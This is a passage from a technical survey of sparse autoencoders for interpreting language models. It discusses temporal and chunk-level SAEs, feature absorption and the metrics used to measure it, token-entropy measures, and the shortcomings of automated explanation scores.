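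Bhalla and colleagues trained these temporal SAEs on Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2b, with about 16,000 latents each. They then trained probes on the latents to predict three properties of tokens in exam questions: the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. The temporal SAEs did better than two existing designs on the first two properties, with little or no loss on part of speech.

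They also measured how abruptly the latents change from one token to the next, relative to how much the model's own activation changes. Lower values in this table mean smoother latents, and all the SAEs are for Gemma-2-2b:

| SAE | All latents | High-level part | Low-level part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| BatchTopK | 0.13 | – | – |

Like the temporal SAE, a Matryoshka SAE splits its dictionary into parts, but it has no term that compares neighbouring positions. BatchTopK doesn't split its dictionary, and it keeps only the largest latent activations in each batch. The temporal SAE as a whole is no smoother than BatchTopK, which suggests that its fast-changing responses have mostly moved into the low-level part.

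However, the separation is incomplete. Bhalla and colleagues found that probes can read part of speech about equally well from the high-level and low-level latents. Absorption, in which a word-specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role, was about as common as in the Matryoshka SAE.

A more basic problem is that once a word such as "mortgage" appears in a text, it stays in the context of every later token. A latent that detects whether certain words have appeared can therefore be as smooth as a latent for finance. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some latents that fired on one text kept firing in the next, so these latents partly reflect earlier text.

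Another of their experiments suggests that much of what persists is specific to the text. In Pythia-160m, they made the latents more persistent by training the SAE to match each position with a random earlier one, up to about 25 tokens back, instead of its immediate neighbour. Probes then became 11 percentage points better at identifying which question a token came from, but 2 points worse at identifying the text's subject and 10 points worse at identifying part of speech.

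Smooth latents can also track properties unrelated to topic, such as response length. Bhalla and colleagues applied a temporal SAE to a dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two responses. Several latents that were more active on rejected responses had expected labels, such as "crime and malicious activities". Others had labels such as "legal and formal language", and their activity correlated with response length. Rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and preferred ones 38.

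### Averaging over longer passages

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, train SAEs on whole passages instead of single positions. They divide documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and average the activations in each chunk:

$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{L_A}\sum_{t=1}^{L_A} h_t$$

Here $L_A$ is the number of tokens in chunk $A$. The Mean-Chunk SAE encodes $\mu_A$ and reconstructs it. The Cross-Chunk SAE also encodes $\mu_A$ but predicts $\mu_B$, the corresponding average for a neighbouring chunk $B$ from the same document. A Joint-Chunk SAE both reconstructs $\mu_A$ and predicts $\mu_B$. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so $\mu_A$ contains no information that attention has carried over from chunk $B$.

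Training an SAE on averages over chunks of text should discourage latents for common function words much more than latents for a topic's vocabulary. In a chunk of 100 tokens, "the" occurs about five times, and usually between three and seven, so it contributes a similar amount to every average. The SAE's constant term can account for most of that contribution. "Mortgage" is absent from most chunks and frequent in a few, so a latent for it still reduces reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues note that averaging preserves surface details along with meaning.

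Predicting a neighbouring chunk should help more, because the neighbour often uses different words. However, two passages from one document usually share names, technical terms, language and formatting. A network with no sparsity limit could explain 68% of the variance in a neighbouring chunk's average activation. Much of the average activation is therefore common to both passages, but this figure doesn't show how much comes from the topic and how much from repeated words.

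Wang and colleagues tested whether a surface rule is enough to explain each latent. Surface rules included exact tokens, fixed phrases, named entities, punctuation and the spelling of programming commands. For five kinds of SAE trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, they drew 1,000 of the 65,536 latents at random. They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to examine ten passages from different documents that strongly activated each latent. A latent passed if one concept or function explained at least six passages and no single surface rule was sufficient.

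34.8% of Mean-Chunk latents passed this test, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for a temporal SAE. With 1,000 latents each, the sampling error is about three percentage points, too small to explain Mean-Chunk's lead. About two-thirds of Mean-Chunk latents failed, but not all of those are lexical, because a latent also fails if the judge finds no pattern.

Surprisingly, the temporal SAE did no better than BatchTopK. One reason could be that only a fifth of its latents are high-level. If 34% of those passed and 17% of the rest did, the total would be only about 20%. The overall pass rate therefore doesn't rule out an improvement in the high-level latents, but it isn't evidence of one.

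A latent that responds only to particular words could also pass the test, because it fails on surface grounds only if a single surface rule explains its firing, and the judge's instructions allow related words to accompany a concept. For example, a latent that fires on "loan", "mortgage" or "lender" in any context could pass as a finance latent. The judge gets only passages where the latent fires, so it can't detect that the latent also fires on "loan" in a text about a museum borrowing a painting. Training a word-count classifier to predict where each latent fires would be a stricter test.

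Wang and colleagues did vary the words and the meaning separately for five patterns of reasoning, such as backtracking, in which someone revises a plan after meeting an obstacle. They chose the best latent in each SAE for each pattern. They then had a language model rewrite 100 passages per pattern in two ways:

- The cue-free version keeps the reasoning but drops words that usually signal it, such as "wait".
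- The cue-only version keeps signal words but removes the reasoning.

The Mean-Chunk latent detected 66% of the cue-free passages about backtracking, while the BatchTopK and temporal latents each detected less than 5%. This is much better evidence than the judge's ratings because the passages don't contain the cues. But the cues came partly from words that had activated the BatchTopK and temporal latents, and the cue-only passages deliberately kept those words. The Mean-Chunk latent might depend on other vocabulary that the rewriting left in place.

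The advantage is smaller on a summary score for all five patterns, which averages how often the latent fires on cue-free passages and how often it doesn't fire on cue-only ones. Three versions of the Joint-Chunk SAE scored 59% to 64%, BatchTopK 46.6% and the temporal SAE 25.9%. A latent that never fired would score 50%, because it would be wrong on every cue-free passage and right on every cue-only one. The chunk-level latents are only 9 to 14 points above that baseline, and the token-level ones are below it.

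Some of the difference comes from how Wang and colleagues scored the SAEs. They originally used a token-level latent's highest value at any token, so a single "wait" could trigger a detection. They then averaged BatchTopK's latents over 128-token chunks and adjusted the cutoff, without retraining. This made its backtracking latent 24 percentage points better at ignoring cue-only passages, but the share of the original backtracking passages it detected fell by 31 points.

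Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages from the same document. The task was to find a passage's partner among 749 candidates of the same length, where the two passages shared at most 10% of their combined vocabulary. Cross-Chunk ranked the partner in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE. Exact word matches can't explain much of this, but related words such as "lava" and "eruption" could. Comparing averaged word embeddings would show how well related words alone identify the partner.

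Another practical drawback of chunk-level latents is that each has only one value per chunk, so it doesn't show which words made it fire. To check whether a latent depends on "mortgage", researchers have to edit the passage and run the model on it again.

### Tying latents to the vocabulary

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, go in the opposite direction and pull each latent toward a token. For a latent with decoder direction $d_i$, they calculate its cosine similarity to the nearest token embedding $w_v$ and add a second term to the reconstruction loss:

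$$s_i = \max_{v} \cos(d_i, w_v) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} - \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pulls them toward the embeddings. A latent's nearest token can change during training, and each latent is named after the token nearest to it when training ends.

In GPT-2 small, 89% to 94% of latents in layers 0 to 10 had a similarity of at least 0.8 to some token embedding. The SAEs still explained as much variance as ordinary ones, 96.5% on average. When Zhang and colleagues instead fixed every latent's direction to an exact token embedding, the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the mean activation. Token embeddings alone are evidently not enough to reconstruct later activations, even though those activations depend heavily on the token.

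The high alignment may be weaker evidence about the latents that matter for reconstruction, because Zhang and colleagues count every latent in a dictionary as large as the vocabulary, including any that rarely or never fire. Training can move those latents onto an embedding without affecting reconstruction. Reporting alignment separately for frequently active latents would show whether the figure holds for them.

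Latents in the ordinary SAEs mostly had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 to the nearest embedding, and none reached 0.8. Yet many latents in Dooms and Wilhelm's SAEs for the same model respond to particular tokens. A latent can apparently respond to a token without pointing toward its embedding, probably because the model's layers have changed the token's representation. Low similarity to the embeddings is therefore not evidence that a latent does not depend on specific tokens.

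High similarity doesn't prove dependence either, because a VASAE latent's name comes from its decoder direction, while its encoder determines where it fires. In a sentence about a cafe on Baker Street, latents named "located", "Street" and "corner" were active near the matching words. But the researchers chose these examples only from strongly aligned latents, after subtracting each latent's average over the sentence, so the examples don't show how typical these matches are. Zhang and colleagues stress that a token name isn't an explanation, and that researchers still have to study when a latent fires and what it affects.

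VASAE therefore makes a latent's possible connection to a token visible, without removing token dependence or moving it elsewhere. This could help researchers choose latents to test, but it could also mislead them if they mistake a latent named "mortgage" for a general finance latent.

### Larger models

Dooms and Wilhelm also trained tokenized SAEs on Pythia-1.4B, which has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activation:

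| Layer | Top-k SAE | Tokenized top-k SAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The lookup table still helps in this larger model, though less in deeper layers. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the gap might narrow with more training.

Dooms and Wilhelm also measured how much of each token's isolated activation the lookup table contained. The share was about 60% in middle layers and 50% in later ones for GPT-2 small, and about 45% and 40% for Pythia-1.4B. If this reflects how much of an activation the token explains, token latents should be less valuable in the larger model, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

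Latents for common words still occur in larger models. Bhalla and colleagues searched the descriptions of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2b and listed 58 latents that respond to "the". That's a lot for one word but a tiny part of a dictionary with more than 30,000 latents. The search wasn't designed to measure the overall share of token latents. For Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a temporal SAE for only 20% of the usual steps and compared its latents visually. The latents clustered much as they had in the smaller models, but the comparison doesn't measure how many depend on particular words.

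In Zhang and colleagues' results on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of aligned latents fell from 92.8% in the first layer to a much lower level in the last, even with a pull toward the embeddings 50 times stronger than in GPT-2 small. The last layer may be no less lexical, though, because Llama has separate input and output embeddings. Activations near the output may be closer to the embedding of the *next* token, which Zhang and colleagues didn't use as an anchor.

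Wang and colleagues come closest to a count in a larger model, finding that 17.2% of BatchTopK latents in Qwen3.5-9B passed their test. This result can't confirm the percentages for GPT-2 small, because the other 82.8% includes both lexical latents and latents with no clear pattern. Repeating Dooms and Wilhelm's experiment on a larger model would be more direct and take little computing power. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would mean running each of the 128,256 vocabulary entries through the model once and recording which latents fire.

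## When a word-specific latent takes over from a general one

A latent for the word "mortgage" can look like a latent for finance. Conversely, a real finance latent can fail to activate on "mortgage" because a separate "mortgage" latent already carries the financial information. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this second effect absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

The main example in "A is for Absorption" comes from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires there instead. Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount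 of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

The model also uses the "starts with S" information in latent 1085. When Chanin and colleagues prompted it for the first letter of "short", removing this latent affected the answer far more than removing any other. The effect disappeared once they took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction.

### Why one active latent costs less than two

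Suppose $f_1$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ is the direction for "short". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The activation is $f_1$ at most S-words and $f_1+f_2$ at "short". An SAE with two latents can reconstruct "short" in two ways:

| At "short" | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the general latent | 1 | 0 |
| Direction of the "short" latent | $f_2$ | $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ |
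| Value of the "short" latent | 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction | $f_1+f_2$ | $f_1+f_2$ |
| Sparsity penalty | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

Both reconstructions are perfect, and the general latent still fires normally at every other S-word. Absorption therefore lowers the penalty without increasing the error. The general latent's encoder only has to compute $f_1-f_2$, which is 1 at other S-words and 0 at "short".

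Chanin and colleagues prove this for partial absorption too. The more of $f_1$ the word-specific latent takes over, the lower the penalty. Their proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder's directions, so the penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$ rather than to $1.41\lambda$, but absorption lowers it either way. Training similarly favors absorption in SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest latents, because absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

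The proof shows that absorption lowers the training loss, and a small experiment shows that training can produce it. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one direction occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair.

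They then let the specific direction occur without the general one 5% of the time. When both were present, the general latent now fired, but at only 0.67 instead of 1. By the same logic, a finance latent is more likely to fail to fire on "mortgage", which is almost always financial, than on "bank".

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear" merge into one latent for fruit. They calculate that merging is worthwhile when the penalty per active latent is at least $\alpha^2k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of specific concepts present at once and $\alpha$ is the size of each concept's distinguishing component. Merging is never worthwhile when $k=1$. This is the case for word-specific latents, because only one word can be the current token, so the threshold doesn't predict when a latent for "short" will stop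 a general one from firing.

### The first-letter test

To measure absorption, researchers need a general property whose correct value they know for every word. Chanin and colleagues chose a token's first letter. It depends only on the token's identity, so if a latent for "starts with S" fails to activate on "short", no difference in context can make that correct.

"A is for Absorption" gave the model a prompt with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by the same phrase for a new word, and read the activation at the new word. For comparison, it trained linear probes on 80% of the tokens to predict the first letter, and tested both the probes and the SAE latents on the other 20%. It used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and also trained new SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

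The test for each letter has four steps:

1. Find the latent that best predicts the letter. Add further latents as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for a general latent that has split cleanly, for example into one for "L" and one for "l".
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but all of these latents miss.
3. At each of these tokens, estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter, compared with its average score for the other letters.
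4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. If the probe classifies 1,000 S-words correctly, the general latents miss 200 of them, and 120 of those meet the last condition, the rate is 12%.

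Chanin and colleagues think this measurement underestimates absorption, since it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed role or the general latent still fires weakly. The measurement also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has moved the letter information to the end of the prompt, so removing a latent at the word itself has little effect.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, use a more flexible version that covers every layer and both of those cases. It is based on the share of the probe's signal that each latent supplies:

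$$\text{share}_i = \frac{z_i\,(d_i \cdot w)}{h \cdot w}$$

Here $w$ is the probe's direction, $h$ is the activation, and $z_i$ and $d_i$ are the latent's value and direction. If the general latent supplies almost none of the signal at "short" and the "short" latent supplies most of it, the word counts as absorbed. This version is also faster, but it doesn't check whether the model uses the information.

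### How often absorption happens

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. Rates were higher in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active latents. They varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found the same two trends. Absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for the Matryoshka design. Both trends fit the two-latent example. A small dictionary may have no room for a "short" latent, and a strict limit on active latents increases the benefit of using one latent instead of two.

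Absorption rates differ widely between studies. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Jakub Dvořák's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* reports 12.7% with an average of 22 active latents and 1.0% with 445. Another study found 49% for an SAE with 65,536 latents and 40 active on the same layer. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gives averages of 24% to 36% for SAEs on four layers of this model, each with a spread of about 20 percentage points. An absorption rate therefore means little without the dictionary size, the number of active latents and the version of the test.

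### Clean examples and missing words

The texts where a latent fires most strongly can reveal that it fires where it shouldn't (poor precision), but not that it stays silent where it should fire (poor recall), because the texts it misses are never among them. Latent 6510 looks like a clean "starts with S" latent, yet its F1 score is 0.81. Even with perfect precision, that score would mean it missed about 32% of S-words.

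Changing the number of active latents doesn't solve this. Chanin and colleagues found that in SAEs with few active latents, the first-letter latents were precise but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones. The best balance was at about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. No SAE's first-letter latents performed as well as the linear probes.

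Latents can also miss words for reasons other than absorption. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that latents in top-k SAEs can drop out when someone rewrites a text without changing its meaning, because their activations fall just below the cutoff for the $k$ largest. This mostly affects rare latents. Low recall alone doesn't distinguish this from absorption, so the absorption test also checks for another latent that carries the missing information.

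If a finance latent does not fire on "mortgage", it might respond only to other financial words, or it might represent finance in general but miss this word because of absorption. Checking which latents supply the finance direction at "mortgage" would help distinguish these two possibilities. A probe that uses many latents can also recover absorbed cases, but it may need an extra latent for each absorbed word.

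Absorption also makes it harder to change a model's behaviour through one latent. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2-2B give the wrong first letter by switching off the latent for the correct letter and turning on one for another letter. This often worked in the best SAEs, but the averages hid large differences between tokens. The edit completely changed the model's output for some tokens and had no effect for others, as one would expect if word-specific latents still carried the correct letter.

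### Nested dictionaries

The best-tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named after Russian nesting dolls. It trains several dictionaries of increasing size, each containing all the latents of the smaller ones. Every dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself. If $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

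$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert h - \hat h_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $M$ is the set of dictionary sizes. In the two-latent example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the general latent fires at "short", this dictionary reconstructs $f_1$ and misses only $f_2$, for a squared error of 1. If the general latent stays silent, the error is 2. Absorption now has a cost.

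Bussmann and colleagues compared ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that still fired on "Lily".

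They also compared a Matryoshka SAE with an otherwise similar BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Both had 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. That seems worthwhile for removing 90% of the measured absorption, but absorption may be easier to prevent for first letters than for other concepts. Nesting protects a general latent only if some smaller dictionary contains it without the word-specific latent. In this SAE, the second-largest dictionary has 30,720 latents, so more than half of all latents appear only in the largest. If the latents for a rare general concept and one of its words are both in that group, the loss does nothing to prevent absorption between them.

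When an SAE's dictionary is too small to give related directions separate latents, the SAE can reduce its error by mixing them into one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging. They trained a single latent on a general direction that was accompanied by a specific one 20% of the time. The latent pointed mostly along the general direction, but its similarity to the specific direction was about a quarter of its similarity to the general one. In the earlier example, the "starts with S" latent would contain a little of the "short" direction.

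Absorption subtracts the specific direction from the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds it, so the two can partly cancel. *Feature Hedging* therefore gives less weight to the errors of the smaller dictionaries in a Matryoshka SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, it used five nested dictionaries and weighted each one's error 0.75 times as much as the next larger one's, so the smallest counted about a third as much as the largest. These SAEs beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests and kept absorption low. The researchers don't expect the weighting to remove either problem completely, because different latents need different weights.

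### Disagreement over the metric

Most evidence about absorption comes from spelling, and newer designs such as *Tree SAE* (2026) still use the first-letter test. Dvořák tried both versions of the metric on capitalisation. Using the *SAEBench* version, which relies on the probe's direction, Dvořák found a single dominant latent for 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction. Using the original version, which removes latents and measures the effect on the model's answer, Dvořák found no such latent for any of 727 tokens on Gemma-2-2B or 273 on Gemma-2-9B.

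The larger model identified capitalised tokens with 91% accuracy, and the original metric detected absorption of first letters at the same layer. The zero therefore wasn't because the model couldn't do the task or because the metric couldn't detect absorption at that layer. Dvořák concludes that the newer metric appears to over-report absorption for capitalisation, a feature the SAE may spread over several latents.

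This is a fair warning, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one researcher's blog post about one property, and the 95% confidence intervals for the 12% and the 3% slightly overlap. The two metrics also measure different things. A "short" latent could carry letter information that the model never uses to answer, and the general latent would then still be an unreliable detector. The original metric has its own weakness. Dvořák found that first-letter absorption rose from 1.1% to 3.0% on this metric as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the newer metric stayed at about 60%.

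## Measuring how token-specific a latent is, and why explanation scores miss it

Researchers can measure how closely a latent is tied to particular tokens by recording the token at every position where it fires and calculating how its activation is spread over the vocabulary.

### Entropy, concentration and conditional firing rate

Let $z_i$ be the latent's value at position $i$ and $x_i$ the token there. The share of the latent's total activation that falls on vocabulary entry $v$ is

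$$p_v = \frac{\sum_{i:\,x_i=v} z_i}{\sum_i z_i}$$

Token entropy measures how evenly these shares are spread:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

If 90% of a latent's activation falls on "bank" and 10% on "loan", its entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits. If the activation is spread evenly over 16 tokens, the entropy is 4 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is 1.4 in the first case and 16 in the second. *TopK Language Models* (2025) uses the same measure for single neurons.

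Because the formula adds up activation over all occurrences, common tokens dominate it. Suppose a latent fires equally strongly on "the" and "amortize", and "the" is 1,000 times as common. Its entropy is about 0.01 bits, almost as if it responded only to "the". Averaging each token's activation over its occurrences before calculating the shares gives 1 bit.

Sample size also limits the measured entropy, which can't exceed $\log_2 n$ for $n$ firings. Ten examples with one firing each give at most 3.3 bits, however broad the latent is.

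A simpler measure is concentration, defined here as the share of a latent's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. It can distinguish latents with similar entropy. For example, a latent that fires evenly on 30 tokens has an entropy of 4.9 bits and a top-30 share of 100%. A latent with 60% of its activation on one token and the rest spread evenly over 1,000 others has an entropy of 5.0 bits but a top-30 share of 61%.

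Neither measure shows how often the latent ignores its favourite token. For that, researchers need the conditional firing rate, which is the fraction of the main token's occurrences at which the latent fires:

$$r = P(z_i > 0 \mid x_i = v^*)$$

where $v^*$ is the token with the largest share.

### Why one number is not enough

The table shows the three measures for five idealised latents:

| The latent fires on | Entropy | Top-30 share | Rate on main token |
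|---|---|---|---|
| Every "the" | 0 bits | 100% | 100% |
| "the", but only in mathematical prose | 0 bits | 100% | 2% |
| Every "dog", "Dog" and "dogs", equally | 1.58 bits | 100% | 100% |
| Every occurrence of 64 equally common first names | 6 bits | 47% | 100% |
| Every token of finance texts, which are 1% of the corpus | high | moderate | about 1% |

The two "the" latents have the same entropy and concentration, although one of them doesn't fire on 98% of the word's occurrences. The "dog" latent looks more spread out than either, but it fires on a single word in three forms. Converting tokens to a base form before the calculation would reduce its entropy to zero. That wouldn't help with the first names, which are different words, so a latent that fired only on a fixed list of names would still look broad.

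A latent can also have high entropy without responding to meaning. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes position latents, which fire according to how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole context. A latent that fires on whatever token follows "the" would also have high entropy. Calculating the entropy over the *preceding* token would identify this latent, because the result would be zero.

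A conditional firing rate near 100% doesn't prove that a latent is lexical, because a real finance latent should also fire at almost every "mortgage". A low rate could mean that the latent depends on context, that another latent has absorbed some of the occurrences, or that the activations are close to the firing threshold. The rate is most informative for an ambiguous word such as "bank", if researchers calculate it separately for each sense.

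*ContextBench* (2025) sorts SAE latents by how often they fire, how diverse their vocabulary is, and whether their activity is local, regional or global. Its counts add up to 81 latents with low vocabulary diversity, of which 50 are local and 16 global, and 57 with high diversity, of which 12 are local and 27 global. Narrow vocabulary and local firing therefore tend to go together, with many exceptions. These latents belong to a benchmark, so the proportions in a whole dictionary may differ.

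### Token-in-context latents

The latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 show why the conditional firing rate matters. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one for "the" in mathematical prose. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had more specialised versions. One made next words such as "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, another did so for "quotient" and "subgroup", and a third for "gauge" and "Lagrangian". These different predictions suggest that the latents carry information about the text's subject, even though they mostly fire on the same token.

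Suppose 100 latents divide the occurrences of "the" among themselves, so that exactly one fires each time. Their conditional firing rates add up to 100%, so they average 1%. In a smaller dictionary with a single latent for "the", that latent's rate would be 100%. The entropy is zero in both cases, so someone looking only at entropy would conclude that the larger dictionary was no more sensitive to context.

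Bricken and colleagues think this kind of splitting also explains why some latents in small dictionaries seem to fire on every instance of a single token. One of them fires on "P" at the start of a word. In larger dictionaries, it splits into several latents that fire on "P" in different contexts.

A low conditional firing rate still doesn't show what kind of context matters. The latent that fires on "the" in machine learning text could be responding to the subject of the text or just to earlier words such as "training" and "neural". Telling these apart requires controlled sentences, as with any latent.

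### How explanation scores work

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers often have a language model write the explanations. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents, lists two explanations for a latent in an early layer of GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 described it as the word "the" followed by certain other words or phrases, and GPT-4o-mini described it as occurrences of the definite article "the".

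The first explanation can't be literally right, because the words after "the" can't affect the latent's value at "the". The model that writes an explanation is given the whole passage, so it can easily make this mistake. The second explanation may be right, but only if the latent fires on most occurrences of "the", and the explanation doesn't include how often it does.

An auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model can use an explanation to predict where the latent fires. There are three common versions:

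- In simulation, the scoring model predicts the latent's value at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.
- In detection, it reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

The *SAEBench* version is a form of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes its score as

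$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_m = y_m]$$

where $M$ is the number of test passages, $y_m$ records whether the latent fires in passage $m$, and $\hat y_m$ is the scoring model's prediction. The score is simply the fraction of correct predictions.

### Why simple token detectors score well

If a latent fires on every "papers" and nowhere else, "the word 'papers'" is a complete explanation. Any language model can check whether a passage contains that word, so the explanation score will be close to perfect. A latent for sarcasm is harder to describe and recognise, and will probably score lower even if it tracks sarcasm reliably. Explanation scores therefore favour latents whose activations are easy to predict, and token detectors are the easiest.

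The choice of test passages also hides errors in the explanation. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" only in its financial sense, but its explanation is "the word 'bank'". The test has 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. If one random passage in 1,000 contains "bank", usually none of the 50 will contain it, and the explanation will score almost 100%. If all 50 inactive passages contained "bank" in other senses, the same explanation would score 50%.

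The opposite mistake is equally hard to detect. If a latent fires on every "mortgage" but the explanation is "texts about finance", the scoring model will correctly accept all the active passages. If 2% of random passages are about finance, it will wrongly accept about one of the 50 inactive ones, for a score of 99%. The correct explanation would score about 100%, only one point higher.

Detection is a little better at exposing an incomplete explanation when the word is very common. Nearly every passage contains "the", so the explanation "the word 'the'" would score about 50% for a latent that fires on only 2% of its occurrences. Fuzzing can still give this explanation a high score. Suppose the active passages have "the" marked and each inactive passage has one random token marked. If 5% of tokens are "the", the explanation gives the correct answer for every active passage and 95% of inactive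 ones, for an average of 97.5%, even though it leaves out the context that determines which 2% of occurrences activate the latent.

Researchers can fix much of this by choosing harder test passages. Of the passages where the latent is inactive, some should contain its top tokens, and some should express the supposed concept in other words. Researchers could also report the score of a simple rule that predicts "active" whenever a passage contains one of the latent's top 30 tokens. If an explanation doesn't score higher than this rule, it predicts the latent's activity no better than a list of tokens does.

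### Scores that don't depend on the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different shortcut in the test data. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small use 17-token passages, cut so that the latent's strongest activation is usually in the middle. In a sample of 500 latents, activation peaked on the centre token in 91.3% of the active passages. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages, so chance is 0.5. The language models that produced the stored scores averaged 0.838.

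Neuronpedia doesn't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code. When Chen assumed that the marks in inactive passages were at random positions, the rule's accuracy was 0.880, and it no longer reliably beat the language models. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

This means that a high score on this data isn't good evidence for an explanation, but it doesn't show that the scoring models used the shortcut. Only 16 test items per scoring model had the centre mark pointing to the wrong answer, and the models rarely followed it on those.

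Chen also built test passages by cutting ordinary text at random places, which removes the position cue. In simulation, a commercial scoring model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between latents. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. The explanations therefore contain information about where latents fire. That information could still be just the name of a token, because shuffling would lower the score whether the original explanation named the right token or the right concept.

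### Trained and randomised models

If explanation scores measured what a model has learned, they should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on several altered versions, then had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and score the explanations, mainly by fuzzing.

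The table describes the versions and summarises the results for Pythia-6.9B:

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights | Explanation scores | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained | high | rises with depth |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | trained | random | similar to trained | low, doesn't rise |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | random | random | similar to trained | low, doesn't rise |
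| Step 0 | as before training | as before training | similar to trained | low, doesn't rise |
| Control | new random vector at every occurrence | trained | near chance | high throughout |

In the re-randomised versions, each weight matrix has random values with the same mean and variance as the trained one. Scores for the trained and re-randomised models were also similar when Heap and colleagues used detection scoring, when they varied the dictionary size, and when they trained the SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much data.

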